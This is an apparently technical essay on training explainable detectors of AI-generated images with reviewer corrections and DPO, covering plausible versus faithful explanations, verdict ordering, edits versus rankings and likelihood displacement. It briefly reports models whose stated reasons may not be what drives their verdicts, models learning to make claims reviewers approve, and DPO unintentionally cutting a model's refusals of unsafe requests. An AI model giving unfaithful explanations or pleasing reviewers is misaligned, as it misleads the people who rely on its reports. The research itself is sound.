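In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without being the other. One of their examples, a component that learns from written explanations to explain a model's decisions, is close to an explaining detector. This training favours plausible text but does not guarantee faithful text. They consider mistaking plausibility for faithfulness dangerous when people act on an explanation, for example when a judge reads why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the stated reasons are the real ones.

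Whether an explanation is founded or unfounded is a separate question again. Suppose the detector's explanation for the waving man is "the left hand has six fingers":

| | The hand has six fingers | The hand has five fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict came from the model's finger count** | Founded and faithful | Unfounded but faithful |
| **The verdict came from pixel traces** | Founded but unfaithful | Unfounded and unfaithful |

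The detector that decides on pixel traces might still give "fake" a probability of 0.98 if someone retouched the hand, but only 0.10 if someone removed the traces. Its explanation, that the hand has six fingers, is true and convincing, so a reviewer would approve it without correction. But a user who relied on that explanation could be badly misled about when the detector works. Lin and colleagues point out that compression easily destroys low-level traces. After someone posts the picture on social media, the detector might classify it as real, although the hand still has six fingers.

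An unfounded but faithful explanation is almost the reverse case. The detector miscounted the fingers in the picture as six and called the picture fake because of that. A reviewer would be right to delete the claim about six fingers, and the corrected text would be true of the picture, but the deletion would also remove the only visible clue to why the detector reached its verdict.

Reviewers can tell the columns of the table apart by counting fingers, but nothing they are shown lets them tell the rows apart. Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point that people who knew how a model reached its output would not need an explanation, so people's judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility. Corrections can even make an explanation less faithful. If a detector accurately reported that neighbouring pixels were too alike, a reviewer might well replace that explanation with one about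 the six fingers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any short explanation leaves out some of what a model computes. By that standard, an explanation that mentions only the fingers is partly faithful if the detector relies on both the fingers and the pixel traces.

### The claim in four premises

For corrections to close all four gaps, four things have to be true, each building on the ones before:

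| Premise | Gaps that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Corrections state the evidence that people rely on | All four |
| Training makes the model's text resemble the corrections | All four |
| The text changes because the model now perceives that evidence | Perception, hidden-signal and faithfulness gaps |
| That evidence now informs the verdict | Hidden-signal and faithfulness gaps |

A developer who only wants explanations that read as if a person wrote them can stop after the second row. Zhou and colleagues want more, since they write that preference training fundamentally reshapes the model's reasoning patterns.

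Reviewers usually know the verdict before they look for reasons, which is a problem for the premise about human evidence. Poletti and colleagues cite a study in which people classified only 61% of images correctly as real or AI-generated. If half of those images were fake, and people guessed whenever they saw no evidence, they recognised only about 22% of the images and guessed the rest. A reviewer who learns that an image is fake may still find something to write about it, much like a model doing label-conditioned annotation.

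*REVEAL* (2025) criticises existing explanation datasets, including the one behind AIGI-Holmes, for containing reasons constructed after the fact. This objection is weaker for corrections than for explanations written from scratch, because a reviewer can check whether a hand has six fingers even if they would not have noticed it on their own. Corrections can therefore contain true evidence even if people would not have relied on it.

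The premise about resemblance is the easiest to test, because anyone can compare the texts before and after training. But a lower DPO loss does not guarantee resemblance, since the loss can fall by more than half while the original text remains far more probable than the correction.

### Better text without better perception

Corrections may also improve a model's text without changing what it can detect. The model may have already detected the sixth finger but not mentioned it. Or it may learn which claims reviewers tend to approve and make those claims more often, whatever the picture contains.

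There is evidence that preference training can work in this second way. *mDPO* (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter multimodal model by DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the images removed. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better, on a test of hallucination. The pairs were not corrections of the model's own text, but a model could learn from text alone to prefer answers without extra fingers.

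Readers also cannot tell from a finished explanation whether the model used the picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that multimodal models can answer correctly, with detailed, coherent reasoning that appears to describe an image, when they have received no image.

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), however, found that DPO can change perception itself. It compared multimodal models trained by SFT or DPO, examining their visual encoders on their own. DPO produced better visual representations, and its training signal focused more on the parts of the image that mattered for the question. This is the best support for the perception premise, but it applies only if training can change the encoder. Zhou and colleagues kept theirs frozen during DPO and trained only parts of the language model and the projector, the learned link between the encoder and the language model.

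A model may still improve with its encoder frozen, because the language model may not yet use everything in the encoder's vectors. An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how large this unused part can be. They built a detector, Forensic-Chat, on the principle that a model should learn to perceive flaws before it learns to reason about them.

Lin and colleagues first took 25,000 photographs and ran each through the part of an image generator that compresses and reconstructs pictures. The copies look nearly identical to the originals but contain the generator's pixel traces. The team trained the encoder to distinguish the two, using one-word answers and leaving the language model frozen. Then they froze the encoder and trained the language model on dialogues about 34,000 other images, half of them real. The dialogues moved step by step from describing the picture to finding flaws and comparing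 them with common sense.

| What Lin and colleagues trained | Average accuracy on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.89% |
| Encoder only | 90.28% |
| Language model only | 93.28% |
| Encoder, then language model | 98.25% |

The untrained model scored below 50% because four of the test sets contain only fakes, and it called almost everything real. Training only the language model, with the original encoder, raised its average score to 93.28% and its scores on the three sets that also contain real images to between 82% and 89%. So the encoder was already providing much useful information that the language model had not been using.

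Corrections might therefore improve perception even with a frozen encoder, by teaching the language model to extract more information from the same vectors. But Forensic-Chat learned from tens of thousands of labelled images, and a more accurate verdict does not prove that the model can detect a particular flaw, such as a sixth finger.

Training the encoder also seems to have improved the explanations. GPT-4o rated their factual accuracy at 3.13 before any training and 3.62 after the encoder stage, although that stage involved no explanations. After both stages the rating was 3.82. However, the rating scheme penalised explanations with a wrong verdict, so some of the increase may come from more verdicts being correct.

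The signals that the encoder learned from the reconstructed photographs were also fragile. On WildRF, a test set of social media images, Forensic-Chat averaged 61.56% with only its encoder trained and 81.08% with the language-model stage added. For compressed and shared images, evidence that people can see may therefore help the detector more than pixel traces do, which is a practical reason to close the hidden-signal gap.

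### Verdicts written before their reasons

Even a model that perceives the right evidence may not use it for its verdict. Giakoumoglou and colleagues built a detector, FOX, in which explanations cannot affect the verdict. They trained a visual classifier, froze it, and then trained a separate language model to explain its verdicts. When they gave the language model information from the classifier's visual features as well as the verdict, the similarity score between its explanations and the reference texts rose from 65.3 to 69.8, and every verdict stayed the same. They state that this information does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. Explanations can therefore improve even if the premise about the verdict is false.

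AIGI-Holmes is less strictly separated, since the same language model produces the verdict and the explanation. But it writes the verdict first. If $v$ is the verdict and $e$ the explanation, the probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi_\theta(v, e \mid x) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(e \mid x, v)$$

The explanation $e$ does not appear in the probability of the verdict, so the words "six fingers" cannot have caused it.

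The explanation may still be faithful despite this argument. The model may have detected the sixth finger before writing anything, and that detection may have produced both the verdict and the explanation. The explanation would then accurately report the cause of the verdict. The order of the text shows only that the model did not reach its verdict by writing out the reasons.

Training on explanations can still change later verdicts, because both come from the same parameters $\theta$. For correction pairs, though, the influence is indirect. If both answers open with the same verdict, its probability contributes equally to both and cancels in the DPO loss:

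$$\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid x, v)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid x, v)}$$

Here $e_w$ is the corrected explanation and $e_l$ is the original. The expression does not reward the model for a more accurate verdict or for basing the verdict on the evidence in the correction. Any change in the verdict is a side effect of changes to the shared parameters.

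Such side effects can be harmful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 50%. Their design that kept detection and explanation separate reached 97.4%, against 93.4% for a version that learned them together. When the two tasks shared only part of the network, detection fell from 96.9% to 94.5% as training continued, while the explanations improved slightly. These results show that better explanations and better verdicts can require conflicting changes to shared parameters, although the models did not use DPO or corrections.

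### Reasons written before the verdict

If a model wrote its reasons before its verdict, the reasons could influence the verdict directly. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) tested whether this changes the decision. Their detector is a multimodal language model that receives the output of both its own encoder and a specialised deepfake encoder. They first trained it to give one-word verdicts. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning to write a rationale followed by a verdict, rewarding only a correct verdict and the right format. Nobody corrected the rationales or supplied examples of good ones.

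To isolate the effect of the rationales, Hopf and colleagues also trained versions of the detector with the order reversed, with an empty rationale, and with more supervised training on verdicts. They ran each version six times and tested it on faces from a different source than the training data. The detector gave only a one-word verdict in all these tests, so the differences come from training and not from anything it wrote during the test.

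| Training after the first stage | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 93.32% ± 0.44 |
| Rationale, then verdict | 93.50% ± 0.42 |
| Verdict, then rationale | 93.23% ± 0.47 |
| Empty rationale, then verdict | 93.28% ± 0.51 |
| More supervised training on verdicts | 93.03% ± 0.64 |

The results fall in the order expected if writing reasons first helps the model learn to decide. But the gain over no further training is only 0.18 points, well within the variation between runs. Five of the six models improved on their starting point, but there is about an 11% probability of at least five improving by chance. Hopf and colleagues therefore call the benefit small and statistically inconclusive.

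Writing the rationale during the test had a much larger, harmful effect, lowering the AUC to 81.63%. Hopf and colleagues attribute this to the model being almost completely certain of its verdict after writing an explanation. AUC depends on ranking images by probability, so it suffers when nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many more verdicts were wrong, but it does suggest that the written reasons affect the output.

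That influence still does not make the reasons faithful. The probability of the verdict is now $\pi_\theta(v \mid x, e)$, which depends on the picture $x$ as well as the explanation $e$, so a model could write about the eyes but base its verdict on pixel traces.

Hopf and colleagues checked for this in 50 correctly classified images by covering either the area that the explanation cited or a similar part of the face that it did not cite. The model's error, meaning 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer, was on average 45% larger when they covered the cited area. For example, an error of 2% with the other area covered would be 2.9% with the cited area covered. The explanations thus pointed to areas that mattered somewhat more for the decision. However, covering an area cannot show whether the model was responding to the flaw it named there, such as unnaturally large eyes, or to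 pixel traces in the same place.

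## Corrections compared with rankings and written demonstrations

DPO works with any two answers to the same input, as long as one is labelled "chosen", so developers could use it without corrections. They could instead have people rank two of the detector's explanations, or write good explanations from scratch and pair them with the detector's own. A correction usually takes longer than a ranking because the reviewer has to find each fault and decide what should replace it.

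In the earlier street scene, the detector reported a sixth finger that wasn't there, correctly identified the lettering on the shop sign as garbled, and missed a shadow that falls towards the sun.

| Feedback | What a person provides | What the model does not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A verdict that this explanation is better or worse than another | Which claims are false, and what should replace them |
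| Demonstration | A new explanation that mentions the shop sign and the shadow | That its own claim about the hand was false |
| Correction | The detector's explanation, without the hand and with the shadow | How the person would have described the picture without a draft |

A ranking of two explanations carries at most one bit of information, since it has only two possible outcomes. If an explanation makes five claims, marking each as true or false has 32 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 5 bits even before the reviewer writes new text.

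*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use an edited answer. Developers can train on the edited text alone as a demonstration, pair it with the draft as a preference, or measure how much the person changed and train the model to reduce that amount. The paper proves that the best choice depends on the users, the data and the model. If people only partly improve a draft, imitating the result can teach the model mediocre answers. A preference pair relies only on the edited text being better than the draft, which is still true in this case.

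### True preference, shallow bias and noise

The main precursor of correction training for detectors is RLHF-V, a method for making general multimodal models describe pictures more accurately. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a worse one into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, the differences people care about, such as whether a claim about a hand is true. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, features that happen to accompany the preferred answers but are not why people prefer them. If the better explanations in a dataset tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss just by writing more. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, such as the choice between "garbled lettering" and "unreadable writing". The model needs more examples to learn the true preference through this noise, but the noise does not push it in a particular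 direction. Nobody can calculate these parts for a real pair, so the equation is only a way of sorting the differences.

Two explanations generated separately may differ in nearly every sentence, although only one or two of the differences matter. They can also be hard to rank. If one wrongly reports a sixth finger and the other a missing shadow, annotators may disagree about which error is worse. A reviewer who edits a single explanation doesn't have to rank errors and leaves the acceptable sentences unchanged. The original and edited versions are then similar in style and length, which reduces shallow bias, and share most of their wording, which reduces noise.

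Corrections can differ much less from a model's output than independently written text does. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) studied summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and their scribes changed 6.17% of the tokens on average when they edited a model's summaries, whereas summaries that people had written independently differed from the model's in 45.59% of tokens.

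Yu and colleagues' claim that editing excludes shallow bias and noise altogether would be true only if reviewers changed nothing but the facts and did so without any pattern of their own. Reviewers who delete false claims without replacing them, for example, make the chosen answers shorter, which introduces a shallow bias towards brevity.

### What 1,400 corrections achieved

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues took 1,400 prompts, some from an existing dataset and some that GPT-4 wrote to elicit image descriptions. Muffin, a multimodal model built around a 13-billion-parameter language model, answered them. People then rewrote each part of an answer that did not match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things.

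The researchers trained Muffin on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected segments. They also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with short, human-written answers, and stopped cropping the training images at random, because cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions.

To test the result, people marked the false statements in each model's answers to 146 questions about pictures. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement of each kind.

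| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before further training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Question answering only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Question answering and corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Question answering and corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination refers only to objects, for which the rate fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The rate of false statements of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 25.7%. Half of this reduction came from question answering alone, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without any corrections.

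The corrections therefore account for the other 9.6 points, or 14 of the 146 answers. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that. The evidence is stronger for errors about objects, which appeared in 18 fewer answers. Under the same assumption, chance would produce that difference about 2% of the time. Training on question answering alone did not reduce errors about objects or positions, so the corrections seem to have taught the model something that the short answers had not.

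A model can also make fewer false statements by saying less. GPT-4V, then the multimodal version of GPT-4, mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the finished RLHF-V model. RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin for informativeness on one test (40.0 against 33.4) but lower for detailed description on another (75.3 against 79.7). These scores don't suggest a large loss of content, though the reviewers were asked to correct false segments, so their edits did little to train the model to mention things it had left out.

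To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. A model trained on 200 corrections had about the same hallucination rate as one trained on all the rankings. This is the most direct evidence that models learn more from each correction than from each ranking, but the two datasets differed in more than the type of feedback. The corrections dealt with Muffin's mistakes, while the rankings came from a project built on a different model. The comparison also ignores annotation time, and fixing two or three errors in a 64-word answer takes longer than choosing between two answers.

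It seems to matter which model's answers were corrected. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on corrections of Muffin's answers, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

The researchers also tried demonstrations from a stronger model, fine-tuning the finished RLHF-V model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers with a false statement rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. Longer answers have more chances to be wrong, so some increase is to be expected. But the researchers also see the result as support for Schulman's argument that demonstrations beyond a model's abilities teach it to make things up. The short answers in VQAv2 had the opposite effect, so demonstrations can reduce false statements if the model can recognise what they describe.

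All of these figures are out of date. Even GPT-4V, the best model in the test, made a false statement in 45.9% of its answers, and several generations of models have since replaced it. Yu and colleagues later applied their method to a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B. On a separate test of common objects, 4.5% of the objects that model mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V.

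### Edited summaries and translations

Professional translators often correct, or post-edit, machine translations before publication. Companies usually keep the corrected text and throw the draft away. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that the draft is worth keeping because the editor has judged it worse than the corrected text. They cite an earlier finding that people rank pairs of translations less reliably than they rate single translations on a five-point scale. Ranking can be hard because one translation may be more fluent and the other more accurate, whereas an editor has a specific improvement in mind.

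Berger and colleagues trained a language model on 7,000 edited translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. For preference training they used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of continually widening it. They scored the translations out of 100 with an automatic metric.

| Training | German: edited version more probable than draft | German: quality | Russian: quality |
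|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on edited versions | 61.7% | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Preference training only | 68.3% | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| SFT, then preference training | 69.9% | 97.48 | 94.40 |

Fine-tuning on the edited German translations made the faulty drafts more probable as well, even though the model never saw them in training. The two versions share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. For Russian, the probability of the drafts rose even more than that of the edited versions. If a developer uses corrected explanations only as demonstrations, the model could likewise become more likely to produce both the correction and the mistake.

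The Russian scores also show the limits of preference training. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and preference training alone raised its score only to 72.90. The model needed to learn the task through SFT first. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that preference training mostly reshapes what a model can already do.

Adding preference training to SFT raised scores by less than one point in both languages. Yao and colleagues also found little benefit from DPO on the edited medical summaries. They trained a small model, GPT-2, and measured how many words its new summaries shared with the edited ones. Plain fine-tuning on the edited text scored 0.381 and DPO scored 0.379. DPO scored slightly higher on another measure of overlap, at 0.301 compared with 0.292. Their own method, which lowers the probability only of the words that the editor removed, scored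 highest on both measures, at 0.394 and 0.320. They think DPO helped little because it penalises the whole draft, most of which the editor had left unchanged.

Fresh corrections are scarce. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that only the English–German collection was large enough for training. One alternative is to reuse corrections of an older model's output. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, tried this at Amazon, training a 120-billion-parameter model on post-edits of translations from earlier systems. The new model's own translations were already better than the edited ones in most respects, though not in style and fluency.

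Plain DPO had no effect. For Hindi, the share of translations that passed all seven of a judge model's quality checks changed by −0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning on the post-edits added 1.8 points. A loss designed for outdated corrections added 14.9 points, and professional translators confirmed most of that gain. This loss makes both the draft and its correction less probable, while penalising the model for moving away from its original answer. The old corrections therefore contained useful information that plain DPO could not extract. Developers who retrain a detector on a better base model may have to collect new corrections, or at least change the loss.

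### Edits by language models

Language models can do the editing at much lower cost. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, a method in which a stronger model revises the answers of the model being trained. GPT-4-turbo revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. The researchers compared the resulting pairs with three alternatives that used the same prompts. The table gives the average change in score over 18 checkpoints of DPO training on two versions of a test of difficult questions.

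| Chosen answer | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | −1.68 | +2.77 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | +0.56 | +2.71 |
| Better of two answers by other models | −0.74 | +2.85 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo, paired with Llama's | −6.94 | −4.40 |

Comparing revisions with new answers is the most informative comparison for corrections, because the same strong model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote both. Training on pairs with new answers made Llama clearly worse, while training on pairs with revisions did much less harm or helped. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences within pairs, which are more common when GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer.

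However, revisions beat rankings only when DPO was replaced with a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With that loss, average gains from revisions reached 2.93 and 4.39 points. Rankings of Llama's own answers gained at most 1.60 and 3.06 points, whichever loss was used.

GPT-4-turbo's revisions were also far from minimal. On average, the original and revised versions shared only 43% of the tokens that appeared in either, barely more than the 39% for two separate answers by Llama. In one example, Llama had written that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three but also added a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. Only the new number corrects a factual error, but DPO does not distinguish between the two changes.

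*VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) reverses the procedure by having GPT-4o insert errors into good answers about pictures, so the edited version becomes the rejected one. For a photograph of four aeroplanes, the number visible is given as four in the chosen answer and six in the rejected one. The two answers in a pair differ by 6 word changes on average, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets, and by 3 tokens in length, compared with 15 to 27.

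Inserting errors into accurate explanations is practical because an editor can do it without seeing the picture, whereas correcting an error normally requires looking at it. But the inserted errors are not necessarily ones that the model would make. A model that never confuses four aeroplanes with six learns little from a pair built on that error, while a correction always starts from something a model wrote. The method also needs accurate explanations to begin with, which developers of detectors lack.

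Wadhawan and colleagues used 30,000 such pairs to train several models with DPO. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for the newer Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These benchmarks cover much more than hallucination, so the figures are not comparable with those for RLHF-V. The results suggest that newer models gain less from such pairs.

### Who finds the fault and who writes the correction

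A correction involves finding the fault and rewriting the text, and a different person or model can do each task.

| Source of the correction | Finds the fault | Rewrites the text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Person | Person | High cost, and omissions that the person does not notice |
| Suggestions carried out by a language model | Person | Model | Ignored suggestions, or changes that nobody asked for |
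| Revision by a language model | Model | Model | Faults that the model cannot see |

Relying on a model to find the faults is a serious risk for detectors. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at recognising texture flaws, so its revisions are unlikely to correct explanations about texture. A person can point out flaws the model misses, which is a good reason for AIGI-Holmes to have people suggest corrections and a model make the revisions.

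*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how well this division works when people do both jobs. Three to five people commented on each answer by a language model, and a separate group edited the answer based on the three comments that agreed most about its quality. At first, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they themselves thought were needed, so the team had some of the work redone.

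Wang and colleagues then trained a language model to revise answers according to the comments, but in a substantial fraction of cases it returned the answer unchanged. They suspect that SFT caused this, because human editors change few tokens, so a model can predict most of the edited text correctly by copying the draft. A general-purpose model may follow suggestions better, but developers should still check that the final text includes each suggested change. If the model ignores the only suggestion and returns the same explanation, the chosen and rejected answers are identical, and the pair gives DPO no training signal. If the model ignores the suggestion but changes the style, DPO trains for the new style instead of the suggested correction.

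### What editors leave in place

People who start from a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer might correct every false claim in an explanation without checking whether it mentions the most important flaw in the picture.

Dhaipule and colleagues measured how closely editors kept to the old system's drafts in 24,220 translations into Hindi. They counted the word changes needed to turn one text into another and divided the count by the text's length. The edited translations had an average distance of 0.426 from the old system's drafts and 0.517 from the new model's translations of the same texts. They were closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the new translation in 23.7%. This shows that the draft's wording survives, but comparing the edited translations with human translations made without a draft would have tested anchoring better. Some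 closeness is also desirable because it keeps the linguistic noise low.

More worryingly, editors may treat false statements and omissions differently. Data from Wang and colleagues offer some support for this. Edits that ignored the comments shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed them lengthened the answers by 33. The researchers' explanation is that deleting text is easier than writing it. However, they measured only length, not how many omissions the editors missed.

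In the fingers example, such an imbalance made the detector mention real flaws less often. The theory of Misra and colleagues gives a more general condition for treating edits as preferences. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a person who receives the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

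where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, with the reward replaced by $-c(x,y)$, the negative of the amount of editing that an answer is expected to need. A pair with $y'$ as the chosen answer arises when the model writes $y$ and the person changes it to $y'$. The opposite pair arises when the model writes $y'$ and the person changes it to $y$. Among all pairs of these two texts, the share in which $y'$ is the chosen one is therefore

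$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $-c/\beta$ as the hidden score. Corrections can therefore replace human comparisons of the two finished texts, but only if people edit as the assumption describes.

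Suppose an explanation would be better with a true remark about a shadow. Reviewers add the remark in 2% of the cases where it is missing and cut it in 4% of the cases where it is present, perhaps to save space. The ratio is 2, so under the assumption the best policy would leave the remark out twice as often as it included it. The reviewers' habit would count in training as a preference for the worse explanation. Misra and colleagues also assume that a person has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible answer. A reviewer who never notices shadows does not meet that condition.

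Editors do add missing information when they need it. In the study by Yao and colleagues, clinicians changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain" for a patient who had none, and "Fish oil" to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day". They were going to use these notes themselves, so they had a reason to care about what was missing. Specific requests may help too. Wang and colleagues encouraged reviewers of computer code to say whether it had enough explanatory comments, and the editors who received this feedback made the answers 782 characters longer on average. A detector's reviewers could likewise be required to list the flaws they see in a picture before they read the explanation, which would at least give them a starting point other than the draft.

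## What direct preference optimisation learns from a small edit

A reviewer might change one word in a hundred-word explanation. The DPO loss compares the two texts as wholes and doesn't mark which word changed or why. Training can therefore also change the probability of words the reviewer left alone.

### Words before and after the edit

Let $m = \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)$ be the margin, which is how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen during training than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and its gradient is

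$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales this push. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor.

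Suppose a detector writes "This is a fake image. The lettering on the awning is garbled, and the lamp post casts no shadow." The awning is in fact legible, but the lettering on a bus is not, so the reviewer replaces "awning" with "bus". Let $p$ be the shared opening, $a$ the corrected word, $b$ the original word and $s$ the shared ending. Then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, p)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, a)}{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, b)}$$

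The text before the edit has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels in the loss. If a reviewer checked five true claims before reaching a false one, the model learns nothing from the reviewer's approval of those five.

The ending has the same words in both texts, but its effects on the gradient do not cancel because it follows "bus" in the chosen text and "awning" in the rejected one. Suppose "garbled" has a probability of 0.9 after "bus" and 0.6 after "awning". Raising the model's raw score for "garbled" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in both contexts would increase its log-probability by about $0.1\varepsilon$ in the chosen text and $0.4\varepsilon$ in the rejected one, shrinking the margin by $0.3\varepsilon$. Training widens the margin, so this part of the gradient makes "garbled" less probable, although the word is right in both texts. A real model can also adjust the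 two contexts separately, which limits the damage.

### When both explanations become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, and very different changes can produce the same margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of these lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.474:

| Change in log-probability of the correction | Change for the original | The correction is now |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 148 times as likely |
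| +2.5 | −2.5 | 12 times as likely |
| −1 | −6 | 0.37 times as likely |

In the last row the model has become less likely to write either text, and the lost probability has gone to texts that nobody reviewed. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which treats DPO as a way of predicting preferences, also notes that both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves.

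In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation uses the vector $W_z$ that a model stores for each token $z$. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the log-probability of $z$ changes in proportion to the inner product $\langle W_z, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$. As an invented example, suppose the vectors have one coordinate for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −0.5). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference between their vectors is (0, −1), because the negation they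 share cancels. The inner products are 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and 0.5 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains most.

Something similar could happen in a detector. If a hand has seven fingers and the reviewer changes "six" to "seven", both words imply too many fingers, so that shared meaning might cancel and the probability of "five" might rise.

Corrections look especially vulnerable because the two texts are so alike. Pal and colleagues (2024) linked displacement to pairs that differ in few tokens, and proposed DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

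$$m_{+} = m - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)\big)$$

For the last row of the table, a penalty with $\lambda = 5$ reduces the margin from 5 to 0, and the loss returns to 0.693.

However, Razin and colleagues found that the number of differing tokens did not predict displacement. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, and in almost every set ranked by token differences the chosen answers became more probable. Their own measure, the CHES score, ranked the sets correctly:

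$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 = \langle H_w, H_l - H_w \rangle$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score predicts more displacement. For a one-word edit the two sums are almost equal, so the score should be close to zero. The score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, as it is after a deletion. The tests did not use corrections, so they do not show whether one-word edits are safe.

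Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, but developers who have paid people for corrections will not want to discard 95% of them.

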